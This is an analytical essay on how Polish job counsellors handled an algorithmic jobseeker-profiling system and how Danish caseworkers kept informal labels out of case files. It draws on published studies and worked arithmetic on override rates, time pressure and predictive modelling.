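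The figure of under 4 percent comes from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, who take it from the 2022 article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. That article lists four ministry evaluations covering 2014 to the third quarter of 2016. Overrides probably became more common after the first months, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues assume, but the figure is only an upper limit and does not show by how much. The best evidence for the system's last years is their 2019 survey, which asked one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 offices.

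In that survey, 18 percent of counsellors said they always changed a result they thought was wrong, 40 percent said they mostly did, 9 percent changed it about half the time, 24 percent mostly left it alone and 9 percent never changed it. If "mostly" means three times out of four, counsellors changed a little under 60 percent of the results they thought were wrong. An override rate of 4 percent would then imply that they thought only about 7 percent of all results were wrong.

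Counsellors may have been that satisfied with individual results. They may also have remembered being more willing to change results than they were. Or they may have already chosen answers with the result in mind, so the profile seldom surprised them.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues report that the ministry never properly tested whether the tool measured employability. Instead, it cited the small number of corrections and the absence of mass opposition among staff in the tool's favour, though it also acknowledged in its statistical reports that staff avoided making corrections.

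In a 2014 report, the ministry studied the reasons counsellors typed for changing a jobseeker's profile. It considered reprogramming the algorithm to predict these changes, though there is no sign that it did so. It also cited past overrides as one argument for redrawing the boundaries between profiles. Counsellors' decisions could therefore affect how the software classified other jobseekers.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues do not say how often each reason occurred. They report that the ministry, in a November 2014 letter, gave counsellors a list of standard reasons to choose from, to encourage changes. A list saves typing, but it can make the record less informative, since a counsellor in a hurry may pick whichever reason is most convenient.

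### Fitting people to the form

The ministry knew before the launch that its questionnaire lacked some common answers. When it tested the question about obstacles to finding work in 2013, jobseekers mentioned homelessness, a criminal record, a lack of contacts and an unattractive appearance. None of these became an answer option, and the designers also dropped "other", probably because the software could not score it. In the 2019 survey, 61 percent of counsellors said they came across answers missing from the lists in at least half of their interviews.

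Counsellors dealt with homelessness in three ways. Some ticked the closest of the 22 listed obstacles, and some aimed for profile III whatever the automatic score. Others kept asking questions until a listed obstacle came up, such as poor health or not being convinced of the need to work.

Asking further questions could harm the jobseeker, even if it seemed the most faithful way to complete the form. Not being convinced of the need to work carried 8 points, the maximum for any answer. Profile II covered a range of 37 points, so this answer alone could move a person more than a fifth of the way from profile I to profile III. A counsellor who asked a homeless man about his motivation might have changed his profile without intending to.

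Only the counsellors who aimed for profile III clearly had a result in mind before they entered the data. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that staff sometimes influenced the classification through the data they entered, but how often they did so is unknown.

Conditional answers raised a similar difficulty. One question was what the jobseeker was able or ready to do to improve their chances. The options included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, going abroad and working without a contract. The ministry's handbook treated all of these as signs of a good attitude, while being ready to do nothing carried an 8-point penalty. If a man offered only to commute for good pay, whether he received the penalty could depend on how the counsellor interpreted that condition. The designers had provided for conditions in the question about the minimum wage, which included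 a conditional answer scored at one point.

This question also went beyond what the law required. Polish labour law requires a written contract, and unemployed people did not have to move house or accept such a long commute. A jobseeker who knew these rights and insisted on them could give fewer acceptable answers.

Some counsellors skipped questions because they thought they knew the answers. For example, they might infer from a history of refused job offers that a jobseeker lacked motivation. But the software already took refusals from the jobseeker's file, so the same refusals could count twice. The jobseeker might also have had good reasons for refusing, or have changed since.

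In the 2019 survey, 82 percent of counsellors reworded the questions and 62 percent changed their order in at least half of the interviews. Every counsellor in the sample helped jobseekers understand the questions at least sometimes. One experienced counsellor said she had to "steer" the conversation on the question about improving one's chances. Such help is sensible when a question is confusing, but it means two people in the same position could receive different points.

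In 2015 the ministry wrote that the algorithm had greatly reduced the variation in staff decisions. The algorithm may have reduced variation in the final step, where nearly all staff accepted the software's proposal. But much of the earlier variation seems to have continued in the interview, where the ministry could not see it.

### Why critics of the tool accepted its results

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the planned repeal of the profiling system, cites a government evaluation in which 44 percent of offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted to change it. Many offices in effect let the computer decide, while others treated its proposal as one part of a wider assessment. Staff sometimes adjusted the profile to match what the jobseeker wanted.

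Research on why people follow computers has focused on individual psychology. A central idea is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows that it is wrong. This does not easily explain the behaviour of Polish staff, many of whom distrusted the tool but still accepted its results.

In 2022, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to study why counsellors rarely overrode the system. They concluded that this reluctance depended on the policy and on the organisation in which counsellors worked. Individual counsellors also differed in how they saw their responsibility for the decision and in their use of workarounds. In 2025, Sztandar-Sztanderska used a mixed-methods study of the same system to develop these findings into the framework of policy, organisational, professional and technological factors.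 The framework draws on research into street-level bureaucracy and how people interact with computers. Other work on the Polish system suggests how each factor could operate.

The ministry wanted uniform decisions but gave counsellors the last word. Polish courts read the rules as leaving each office to weigh the 15 factors case by case, so that the help would suit the person. Counsellors therefore had good legal grounds to depart from the software's result. But no rule defined who belonged in which profile, so they could not point to a rule that the result violated. They also knew that the ministry could see any change they made.

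Managers then decided how to interpret the policy in their own offices. One senior manager wanted exceptions for motivated clients because good results brought bonuses. This manager compared helping jobseekers to a race and would not make somebody with "one leg shorter" take part. This gave staff little encouragement to move people with poor prospects from profile III to profile II, where they could compete for the same places. Counsellors also often interviewed people in shared rooms, where jobseekers might not mention a health problem or criminal record that would have justified changing their profile.

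A counsellor's professional outlook affects whether she notices a mistake in the profile. Staff in the offices that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska visited believed that most people in profile III wanted health insurance and had no interest in a job. For a counsellor who believes this, a profile III result confirms what she already thought. A counsellor who treats the interview as a diagnosis has more reason to ask whether the profile fits.

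The software made accepting a profile easier than changing it, because only a change required an explanation. A counsellor who knew roughly which answers led to which profile could avoid explaining by changing an answer before the software calculated the profile.

This explanation fits the Polish evidence better than automation bias alone, particularly the many offices with no overrides. It is less clear how much each factor contributed. All offices had the same law and software, so these cannot explain why offices differed at any one time. Differences in management, working conditions, staff and the local mix of jobseekers can explain it, but the 2019 survey reached only one counsellor per office, so its results cannot show whether caution was particular to that counsellor or common across the office.

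Changes over time also do little to explain why results were so rarely changed, because the list of standard reasons, which made overriding easier, arrived as the first rush was ending and shortly before the ministry moved the boundaries between profiles. Automation bias may also have played some part. A counsellor can think poorly of a tool in general and still give its proposal too much weight in a particular case.

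### How profiling ended

The ministry kept the questionnaire, the points and the formula secret, arguing that jobseekers would otherwise manipulate their answers. In 2014 an online magazine, *Dziennik Internautów*, published a leaked questionnaire and the handbook for staff. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, asked for the algorithm in the summer of 2015 and sued when the ministry refused. On 5 April 2016 an administrative court in Warsaw ruled that the algorithm was public information.

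The ruling allowed outsiders to examine the scoring, but it did not stop the profiling. The ministry's worry had some basis, because AlgorithmWatch reports that some jobseekers used the published rules to influence their results. But the data was also unreliable when the rules were kept from jobseekers, because counsellors interpreted the answers in their own ways.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which found a breach of the constitution in 2018 (case K 53/16). The ground was narrow: a minister's regulation set out which data the offices could use for profiling, but the constitutional right to privacy requires a statute to govern the processing of personal data. The judges also objected to the questionnaire, which specified and so modified the factors in the regulation, mainly because a questionnaire is not a law.

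Parliament could have met the objection in the ruling by moving the list of data into the statute. The ruling was not based on whether the points were sensible, the quotas were fair or counsellors had any real control over the results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that, even after that change, the algorithm would still have departed from the law, which provided for help suited to each person's needs and contained no quotas.

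The Supreme Audit Office, which examines public spending, found the exclusion of people in profile III discriminatory and contrary to the right to equal treatment, and concluded that the lack of support had helped keep them unemployed. According to AlgorithmWatch, the office also criticised the different scoring of women and men and found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. Faced with the judgment and the audit, the government withdrew profiling in 2019.

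## What Danish caseworkers know but do not write down

Polish counsellors had to turn what they knew about a jobseeker into ticks on a form, whereas caseworkers in a Danish job centre kept part of what they knew out of the computer. *We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how these caseworkers sorted people on cash benefits, Denmark's basic support for people with no job and no unemployment insurance.

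Two of the researchers spent four weeks in total at the job centre, a large one in the capital region, between autumn 2018 and spring 2019, and observed and interviewed seven caseworkers. They usually followed a caseworker for a day, through paperwork, meetings and lunch, and came back the next day for more observation and an interview of an hour or more. Only two of the seven had trained as social workers. The others included a teacher, a sales manager and a substance abuse counsellor, and two of the seven had once been in the welfare system themselves. *Discretion and Public Digitalisation* (Petersen, 2021), a dissertation that includes the study, draws on three years of fieldwork in two municipalities, Gladsaxe near Copenhagen and Syddjurs in Jutland.

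Denmark already had a national prediction tool, but the caseworkers did not yet have one for their cases, so they had no computed result to override. The study is therefore evidence about how caseworkers themselves classify jobseekers and what data this produces. The municipality wanted a prediction tool, and computer scientists on the same research project were testing whether the centre's records could predict long-term unemployment. The caseworkers knew about the tests, which may have made them more guarded about what they wrote down, or more inclined to mention AI when they explained why.

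### Two match groups and a grey area

The caseworkers had to decide whether a person could take a full-time job within three months. Anyone who could do so belonged in match group 2.2, "ready to work", while people whose other problems prevented this belonged in 2.3, "ready for activation measures". These measures were courses and similar programmes that test and build up the ability to work. The law had once divided cash-benefit recipients into five groups. The study did not cover the twelve other match groups that the law still had for people under 30 and others outside the ordinary rules.

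Petersen and colleagues give two easy examples. Anne, 32, has a degree in marketing and wants a job but lacks experience, so she belongs in category 2.2. Carsten, 50, has schizophrenia and a history of drug and alcohol problems, and has never held a permanent job. His caseworker can place him in 2.3 without a long assessment.

People in 2.2 had to look for work, which at this centre meant sending at least two applications a week. If they didn't, the caseworker was supposed to have their payments stopped temporarily. Caseworkers found it much harder to make demands of people in 2.3 or to sanction them, because they had to take their other problems into account.

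The two groups also differed in how much proof they required. To put somebody in 2.3, a caseworker needed documents, such as medical records describing an addiction or a mental illness. These could arrive too late or contain too little detail, and some people refused an examination or didn't turn up at the doctor's. Caseworkers described people who were too ill for a normal job but could not document it as being in a grey area, and often put them in 2.2 against their own judgement. One caseworker said that you had to be "almost dead" to be placed in 2.3. Another described a man who had not worked for eight years and who, the caseworker thought, clearly would not be back at work within three months, but who could not be put in 2.3 without the documents.

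Political pressure also favoured placing people in match group 2.2. In 2018 the government wanted to move 20,700 people there from 2.3, and managers at the centre restricted moves from 2.2 to 2.3. A 2.2 in the file could therefore mean that a person was fit for work or that nobody had yet proved otherwise. The caseworkers took the match group mainly as a record of somebody's rights and duties, and looked elsewhere for a description of the person.

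No software proposed these groups, but the demand for documents had an effect similar to that of a computed result that is hard to change. It made 2.2 the default for doubtful cases, and a caseworker who disagreed had to do extra work to choose another group.

### Light, heavy and coming

Among themselves, the caseworkers added adjectives to the match groups. Petersen and colleagues collected these informal classifications and some of the caseworkers' reasons for using them.

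| Informal classification | Who belonged in it | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Light" or "good" 2.2 | People able to work, including those who wanted a job, "the lazy", "the tired" and those who tried to cheat | The ordinary duties applied, but a "lazy" person called for a different approach from a keen one |
| "Heavy" or "bad" 2.2 | People who did not fit the group, had been there for long, did not want to work or smelled of alcohol | Different treatment from a "good" 2.2, sometimes with fewer demands |
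| "Coming" 2.3 | People waiting for the documents they needed to become 2.3s | Colleagues knew that the match group was probably temporary |
| "Light" or "best" 2.3 | People who might manage part-time work or move to 2.2 with support | Invitations to a course in job skills |
| "Heavy" or "permanent" 2.3 | People with addictions or mental illness, people with a violent background, "those who complain" | A specialised team, and a caseworker with suitable skills |

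Caseworkers used "good" to describe a person's ability to work, so a "good" 2.2 could also be lazy. "Heavy" could be a reproach, but combined with "mentally ill" it suggested somebody who was struggling through no fault of their own, and whom a caseworker would be slower to blame for missing a requirement.

The classifications affected who got help. A caseworker who ran the job skills course invited only the "best" 2.3s, because they were the most likely to become 2.2s. This may have been a sensible use of a course aimed at people close to employment, but it also resembles creaming, since those with the poorest prospects were not invited. The team for "heavy" 2.3s divided its cases by each colleague's strengths, such as working with people who had addictions. A warning that somebody was aggressive also helped caseworkers protect themselves in meetings.

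Petersen and colleagues describe no separate routine for "coming" 2.3s. These people formally had the duties of a 2.2, although their caseworkers expected them to leave that group once the papers arrived. The label at least kept colleagues from assuming that the formal group matched the caseworker's judgement.

Caseworkers passed the labels on in meetings and everyday conversation, and somebody who took over a case usually kept its label. The case management system showed the new caseworker who had handled the case before. The labels stayed in use even though staff left often.

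### Lene's two applications

A caseworker's informal label could affect how much was asked of a jobseeker. "Lene" (a pseudonym) was formally a 2.2, but her caseworker regarded her as "heavy" and thought that just getting up in the morning was hard for her. The law required her to make at least four job applications over two weeks, but the caseworker asked for two.

The caseworker knew this was against the law and told the researchers so. The caseworker should have reported the missing applications to the sanctions team, but expected that doing so would achieve nothing and that Lene would "have finally snapped", and preferred to try something gentler first.

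This decision rested on two beliefs that the match group did not include: that Lene could not manage four applications, and that the threat of losing her benefit would not change this. Both are plausible, but either could be wrong, and the study did not track how Lene fared afterwards. She might have managed three applications with some help, for example, or needed a break from applying altogether.

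The lawful alternative was to gather medical evidence and move her to 2.3. That could take a long time, and it might fail if her doctor's records were too sparse. In the meantime, "heavy 2.2" worked as an unofficial third group with lighter duties.

The caseworker did not change Lene's classification but chose not to apply its requirements. A count of changed match groups would not include this decision, just as Polish override statistics did not include the exceptions for people in profile I. Because the caseworker reported nothing to the sanctions team, Lene's sanction record would also look the same as that of a jobseeker who had sent all four applications.

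### Why the labels stayed out of the file

The caseworkers could have written the labels down. Petersen and colleagues stress this because earlier research had mostly blamed such gaps on computer systems with no room for informal knowledge. The Polish questionnaire had this flaw, and a box for homelessness would have solved part of the problem, but the Danish caseworkers would probably have left a new text field empty.

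Caseworkers kept words like "heavy" and "light" out of the files partly because people had a right to read them. One caseworker asked the researchers how they would feel if somebody described them that way. The caseworkers also thought that outsiders would misunderstand the words. Colleagues discussing what to do next knew what "heavy" referred to, but a management consultant, a programmer or the jobseeker might see only an insult or a diagnosis. The caseworkers also avoided this language with the centre's consultants.

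The caseworkers also worried that a written label would stick. One said that somebody who never did what they were supposed to might slowly change but keep the bad label for too long. Another took over the case of a man whom a colleague had described as aggressive, did not find him aggressive, and was free to judge him differently. The staff expected computers to make this problem worse by storing labels and spreading them to situations they were never meant for. They were happy to leave the labels out, because a program could not make meaningful predictions about people without them.

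Petersen and colleagues regard these as moral reasons, and much of what the caseworkers told them supports this. But they studied the reasons people give for their actions, so their method was not designed to uncover motives people would rather not mention. Lene's caseworker also had an obvious reason to write nothing, because an honest note would have documented a breach of the law. Leaving labels unwritten also protected staff from questions by managers who wanted fewer people in 2.3. Concern for the jobseeker and self-protection both led caseworkers to leave the field empty, and seven interviews cannot separate the two motives.

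### What a program would miss

The study's conclusion about AI can be set out in three steps:

1. A program trained on case records can use only the information in those records.
2. The records omit some of the grounds on which caseworkers decide.
3. The program's output therefore omits those grounds too.

The first step is true almost by definition, although developers can add other sources, such as tax data. The evidence for the second comes from one job centre, but includes more than the interviews. The computer scientists built their early models around people's match-group histories and soon found that the records barely explained why people had moved between groups. The most common registered reason for leaving a match group was "other" or "change to other match group". The developers often could not tell whether a case had ended with a job, which was the outcome they wanted to predict.

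This second finding somewhat weakens the moral explanation. "Found a job" isn't sensitive information, so a caseworker has no reason to hide it. It probably went unrecorded for an ordinary reason, such as badly designed codes or rushed staff, and better codes or wage records might supply it without exposing anyone's character.

The existing data could also mislead. The man who had been out of work for eight years was registered in match group 2.2 because documents were missing. His caseworker did not treat the match group as a measure of his ability to work, but a program could make that mistake.

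The third step is correct if "grounds" means the caseworker's actual reasons. A program without the label "heavy" cannot use that label, but it may not need it, because other data can carry some of the same information.

### Whether other data can stand in

Petersen and colleagues raise this reply themselves. Caseworkers often regarded people as "heavy" if they had been out of work for many years. An employment service can record how long someone has been unemployed, so a program could use that information even if the word "heavy" never appeared in its data.

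How well this works depends on how closely the recorded fact follows the label. For a person with recorded data X, the chance of still being unemployed after a year (U) is

P(U | X) = P(U | X, heavy) × P(heavy | X) + P(U | X, light) × P(light | X).

The program gives each person an average of the risks for "heavy" and "light" people, weighted by how common each group is among people with the same data.

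Suppose match group 2.2 contains 100 people, of whom caseworkers consider 30 heavy and 70 light, and that 90 percent of the heavy group and 20 percent of the light group will still be unemployed after a year. If the program has only the match group, it gives everyone a risk of 41 percent, which is far too low for the heavy group and far too high for the light group. Now suppose it also has data on who has been out of work for more than five years, which is true of 25 of the heavy group and seven of the light group.

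| Data available to the program | People | Risk score | Heavy people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match group only | 100 | 41% | 30 |
| More than five years out of work | 32 | 75% | 25 |
| Five years or less | 68 | 25% | 5 |

The table assumes that time out of work makes no difference once the label is known. Recording the length of unemployment recovers much of what the label would have added. The score is still inaccurate for the five heavy people with a short spell of unemployment, who score 25 percent when their risk is 90 percent, and for the seven light people with a long one. Somebody who fell seriously ill last year could be among the five.

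Petersen and colleagues object that nobody knows whether caseworkers consider all long-term unemployed people "heavy". That is true, but researchers could find out by asking caseworkers to label a sample of cases anonymously, outside the official files, and testing how well the recorded data predict the labels. A second objection is that a program cannot smell alcohol on a jobseeker. It may still have data on missed appointments, though a sick child or an unreliable bus could cause those just as easily as drinking.

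Their third objection is that there is no stable answer to who "really" is a 2.2. This is convincing against a program meant to find a person's true match group, since the group depends on paperwork and judgement. It is less convincing against a program that predicts whether a person will have a job in a year, because that does not depend on what anybody thinks of the person. The study did not test whether the caseworkers' labels help to predict this.

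Stand-ins are much less reliable when the program is supposed to advise on what to do. Suppose sanctions have no effect on the 100 people above. Caseworkers spare everyone they consider heavy and sanction 20 of the light ones. After a year, four of those 20 are still unemployed (20 percent), compared with 37 of the other 80 (46 percent). In the records, sanctions would appear to get people into work, but only because caseworkers protected the people with the worst prospects and did not record that they were doing so.

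Adding time out of work to the comparison would not remove the error, because people unemployed for equally long would still include both heavy and light jobseekers. An office that acted on the figures might begin to sanction people like Lene, whose caseworker thought sanctioning her would be useless or harmful. The missing labels can therefore distort advice about treatment more than they distort a forecast.

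Petersen and colleagues suggest using AI to find, organise and combine case records instead of making predictions. They also cite an earlier design project at a job centre, in which caseworkers asked for forecasts of waiting times, such as how long a medical record would take to arrive. These forecasts would be useful for "coming" 2.3s, whose main difficulty was a missing document, but less useful for people who refused to see a doctor.

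### The case against unrecorded judgement

The caseworkers kept labels out of the file partly because jobseekers could read it. But jobseekers have that access so that they can find and dispute what officials write about them. A woman whom the staff regard as a "heavy" 2.3 might never hear about the job-skills course, even if she would have liked to try it, and she would have no refusal to appeal and no text to correct. Nobody outside the team can examine or challenge labels that exist only in conversation, as outsiders could with the Polish profiles, which were on record.

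Some of the labels also make prejudice more likely. The "heavy" 2.3s included people with an addiction or a violent past, which affects what help they need and which caseworker should provide it, but also "those who complain". A person who objects to a decision may confirm a reputation for being difficult without ever learning that she has one. Caseworkers distinguished "the lazy" from "the tired", and it takes some skill to tell either from a person with depression. The centre did not require earlier experience in the field, although all caseworkers had to attend courses. Petersen and colleagues did not examine whether staff applied the harsher labels more often to some kinds of people, and nobody could find this out from the files.

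Unwritten labels do not necessarily fade either. The caseworkers took over most labels from colleagues, often before they knew the person well. The man with a reputation for aggression was lucky that his new caseworker made up her own mind. If others in his position were less lucky, a reader of the files would not know. A written note can become outdated, but it has a date, so a reader can see how old it is.

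Lene's case also raises a problem of equal treatment. A jobseeker with the same difficulties but a stricter caseworker could lose her benefit for sending only two applications in two weeks. The leniency depended on whom an official understood and sympathised with, although nothing in the Danish study suggests favouritism like that of Boston's housing staff. It could also end if Lene's caseworker left, because the next one might find that a jobseeker classified as 2.2 had sent half of the required applications, with no explanation in her file.

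The caseworkers still have a good answer in Lene's case. A complete record would probably have led to a sanction against her, though her caseworker believed she could not do what the law demanded. Equal treatment would then have meant that everyone in her position was treated just as badly.

A more modest record could meet most of the objections. The caseworker might leave out "heavy" and note that Lene finds it hard to get up in the morning, that she will send two applications in the next two weeks, and that they will review this in a month. Lene could read the note without feeling insulted and correct it if it was wrong. A successor could see the reason for the arrangement and when to review it. But a caseworker could not safely write this note while the law required at least two applications a week and had no exception that fitted Lene. In cases like this, better documentation would not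 be enough unless the rules also let caseworkers make exceptions openly.

### The match groups after the reforms

Denmark has since begun to introduce more exceptions of this kind. A reform of employment services takes effect in three stages, on 1 February 2026, 1 July 2026 and 1 January 2027, according to the City of Copenhagen's memo *Orientering om beskæftigelsesreformens lovikrafttrædelser 1. februar* (2026). Municipalities no longer have to run a job centre. They also have less money, since the reform is supposed to save 2.7 billion kroner a year (Larsen 2026, in *Dansk Metal*).

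*Færre målgrupper* (2025), a fact sheet from the employment ministry (Beskæftigelsesministeriet), describes a reduction from thirteen target groups to five that keeps "job-ready" and "activity-ready" people separate. These are the current names for the two match groups the caseworkers knew as 2.2 and 2.3. The change comes in the last stage, and in 2026 *IT-nyhedsbrev*, a newsletter from the national labour market agency (STAR), still gave 1 January 2027 as the expected date for the new main law.

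Since 1 July 2026, caseworkers have been able to exempt people from job-search meetings and from programmes. An earlier issue of STAR's *IT-nyhedsbrev* (2026) explains that the system marks each exemption because municipalities and unemployment insurance funds wanted caseworkers to make an active, professional assessment of each person. Some leniency that once depended on an informal label can now be recorded. However, the exemption does not cover job applications, so it would not have applied to what Lene's caseworker did. A mark alone would also not show why a caseworker had made an exception.

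The planned rules on sanctions would matter more to Lene. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Ti centrale initiativer*, a summary of the reform, estimates that nine in ten sanctions will disappear for people further from the labour market. If the authorities define these people as the activity-ready group, Lene would benefit only if her caseworker could move her into it. The grey area would then become more important, because people stuck in the job-ready group for lack of documents would miss out on the milder rules. The ministry's timetable, *Udmøntnings- og ikrafttrædelsestidspunkter for Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025), also includes a stronger focus on jobs when caseworkers sort cash-benefit recipients, which could keep more people in the job-ready group. It scheduled 1 February 2026 as the date for a legal basis allowing municipalities to process personal data with AI.

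A separate reform of cash benefits, in force since 1 July 2025, abolished the 225-hour rule, according to guidance on Retsinformation, the state's legal database. The rule had tied full benefits to a minimum amount of work each year. Caseworkers in the study had drawn one of their informal criteria directly from this rule, counting people who could work 225 hours a year among the "light" 2.2s.

The cash-benefit reform also tied young people's benefits to their classification. A person aged 25 to 29 whom the caseworker classifies as activity-ready can receive an extra 2,590 kroner a month, according to Københavns Kommune. BL (2024), an association of non-profit housing organisations, gives the example of Jan, who is 28, has anxiety and has dropped out of education several times. His caseworker wants him to try again and so has not classified him as activity-ready, which means he does not get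 the supplement. The caseworker may be right about education, but Jan now has a financial reason to ask for the reasons for that judgement in writing.

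## How lack of time affects overrides

A consultation in a Danish job centre normally lasts 20 minutes, and the caseworker has about 10 more minutes to prepare for it and write it up, as Flügge and Møller describe in *The Role of Physical Cues in Co-located and Remote Casework* (2022). Polish counsellors had far less time for the interview that decided a jobseeker's profile.

To see what this could do to overrides, call a classification wrong if the counsellor would reject it after looking into the case properly. Leaving aside overrides that are themselves mistakes, the override rate is

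r = e × d × a,

where e is the share of classifications that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that the counsellor notices, and a is the share of noticed errors that she goes on to correct. A hurried interview produces worse data and so raises e. A counsellor who has barely looked at the case notices fewer errors, which lowers d. And because changing a result takes more work than accepting it, a counsellor with a full waiting room may leave a result that she knows is wrong, which lowers a. Lack of time can therefore produce more errors and fewer overrides.

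### Polish interview times

In 2014, Poland had an average of 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, according to ministry data that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, and some offices had more. The reform added profiling to counsellors' work without addressing the staff shortage. In one short-staffed office, shortly after profiling began, an interview took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. The national average was 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes at most.

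The last two figures do not show that interviews became shorter. If the 69 percent averaged three minutes and the rest averaged ten, the overall average would still be about 5.2 minutes. But there is no sign that interviews became longer after the first rush. The national figures come from the computer system, so they may leave out any conversation before the counsellor opened the form.

An average caseload alone did not require interviews this short. Profiling 234 people for seven minutes each takes 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. But counsellors had other duties, and in the first months they also had to profile the backlog of people already registered.

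### Too little time to notice an error

The counsellor had 16 questions to ask the jobseeker. A 5.2-minute interview leaves about 20 seconds for each question and answer, and a four-minute interview leaves 15. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some of the questions directly. At this pace, a counsellor has little chance to learn anything that might make her doubt the result.

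Flügge and Møller watched an experienced caseworker in Denmark who had time to prepare for a meeting with a woman on maternity leave who had received public support for almost a decade. The caseworker read the notes from the woman's first and most recent consultations and learned that the woman was working on her self-esteem and that another department was already in touch with her. In the meeting, the caseworker suggested assessing how much the woman could manage before she started any schooling, and did not press her about her other problems. A counsellor with four minutes for the whole interview could hardly have read those notes, and would have had less reason to question a classification that expected too much of the woman.

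*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. In its example, a program has labelled a photograph as showing a person driving. Checking the label is quick, but judging whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. Checking a jobseeker's profile is more like the second task, since the counsellor has to weigh health, motivation and local jobs against each other.

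The Polish figures give a rough idea of how much may depend on whether counsellors notice errors. If 20 percent of the profiles were wrong, an override rate of 0.58 percent would mean that counsellors corrected 2.9 percent of the errors. Their answers in the 2019 survey imply that they corrected about 60 percent of the errors they noticed, in which case they noticed only about 5 percent of all errors. If they corrected just 10 percent of those they noticed, they noticed 29 percent. The error rate is an assumption, and the survey came five years after the override figure, so we can't tell whether overrides were rare more because counsellors missed errors or because they left errors they noticed uncorrected. But they could have corrected most of the errors they noticed and still had a very low override rate.

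### Extra work only for those who disagree

If one Polish counsellor held 60 to 70 seven-minute interviews in a day, the interviews alone would take between seven hours and eight hours and ten minutes. With 65 interviews, she would have 25 minutes left in an eight-hour day, without any break. If giving the required reason for changing a profile took her five minutes, including the time to think about what to write, she could change at most five profiles in that time.

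| Override rate | Overrides among 65 people | Extra time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58% | 0.4 | 2 minutes |
| 4% | 2.6 | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 6.5 | 33 minutes |
| 20% | 13 | 65 minutes |

The counsellor would have had time for occasional overrides in such a day, but not frequent ones. At the recorded rate, she would change about two profiles a week. Her 25 spare minutes a day would allow five changes, or nearly 8 percent of cases. The time needed to give reasons may have kept the override rate from becoming high, but it cannot by itself explain why the rate was below 1 percent.

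A counsellor decides about one jobseeker at a time while others wait, rather than planning her overrides for the whole day. An override that takes five minutes would use 71 percent of a seven-minute interview, but only 17 percent of the half-hour that a Danish caseworker has for each consultation. The shorter the interviews, the more an override seems to take time from the next person in the queue.

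### What haste does to the data

A counsellor who has no time to ask a question may guess the answer, and the system records her guess in the same way as an answer from the jobseeker. If she suspects that a man does not want to work and ticks the boxes accordingly, the software may put him in profile III. This will seem to confirm her suspicion, even though the result is partly based on it. She is also the only person who checks the result, and the lack of time that led her to guess makes her less likely to notice the error.

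Small error rates add up over a long form. If each of the 16 answers has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a form contains at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56 percent.

Most of these mistakes would not change the jobseeker's profile. But a single answer could be worth eight points, so one mistake could move someone with 52 to 59 points into profile III.

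Haste was one cause of bad data, but perhaps not the main one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues blame the compulsory interview and the poor questionnaire. The official interviewing jobseekers could strike them off the register, so they had reason to express the views the office expected. Some questions, such as whether the person was looking, or had looked, for work independently, suggested the right answer. In the 2019 survey, 66 percent of counsellors said that jobseekers had difficulty answering some of the questions.

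More time would help with some of these problems. A counsellor who has 15 seconds for a question cannot explain it, but with a few minutes she could. But a jobseeker who fears losing his health insurance has the same reason to hide his doubts about working, however long the interview is.

### The closure of Danish job centres in 2020

On 12 March 2020, Denmark suspended its normal employment measures because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and caseworkers began calling newly unemployed people from home. Flügge and Møller had planned to study algorithms in job centres. Instead, they interviewed six caseworkers at three centres by telephone nearly every week from April to June, more than 60 interviews in all. They later held 18 more telephone interviews and spent 22.5 hours observing work at two of the centres.

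In *From Efficiency to Care*, Flügge and Møller report that "Peter", a composite of several interviewees, normally held 25 interviews a week and spent almost half of the interview time explaining rights and duties. Because Peter is a composite, these figures are illustrative, not averages. If they are typical, a 20-minute consultation leaves little more than ten minutes for everything else, including finding out what the jobseeker needs.

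Until 15 May, talking to the job centre was voluntary, and caseworkers did not have to explain duties or threaten sanctions. Caseworkers called the conversations "care-conversations" and used them to find people who were lonely or vulnerable. One caseworker said people were happy to get a call and to know that someone had not forgotten them.

Classifications became coarser during the closure. Job centres usually have up to three months to classify a newly unemployed person, but caseworkers often did it in a single call. They also skipped the usual tests of whether people who said they could not work were able to, because they reasoned that anyone in need should get support and that a later assessment could correct mistakes. They often accepted a person's word without the medical documents that caseworkers at the other Danish centre had needed.

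The study suggests that when caseworkers save time on one task, they do not necessarily use it to classify jobseekers more carefully. They used it to reach more people and ask how they were. But the study cannot isolate the effect of time, because unemployment rose by between 30 and 200 percent in the three municipalities while the rules were suspended. Over the telephone, caseworkers also lost cues they had relied on, such as a handshake or the smell of alcohol. No algorithm proposed the groups, so caseworkers had no automated classification to override.

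In one episode, busy staff did go against their software. When the duties returned in mid-May, the law allowed first consultations by telephone, but the case management system still warned that these did not count. Most of the caseworkers recorded them as telephone consultations anyway. One, who also had management duties, entered them as in-person meetings and added a note that they had taken place remotely. The caseworkers could be sure the warning was wrong because they knew the law had changed, whereas a counsellor can rarely be that sure about a jobseeker's prospects.

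### Automation bias or agreement with one's own view

If automation bias is the main reason for rare overrides, counsellors will accept too many wrong results even when they have plenty of time. The EDPS describes two experiments in which professionals followed wrong advice. In the first, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience. In the second, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short texts, and their choices became less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

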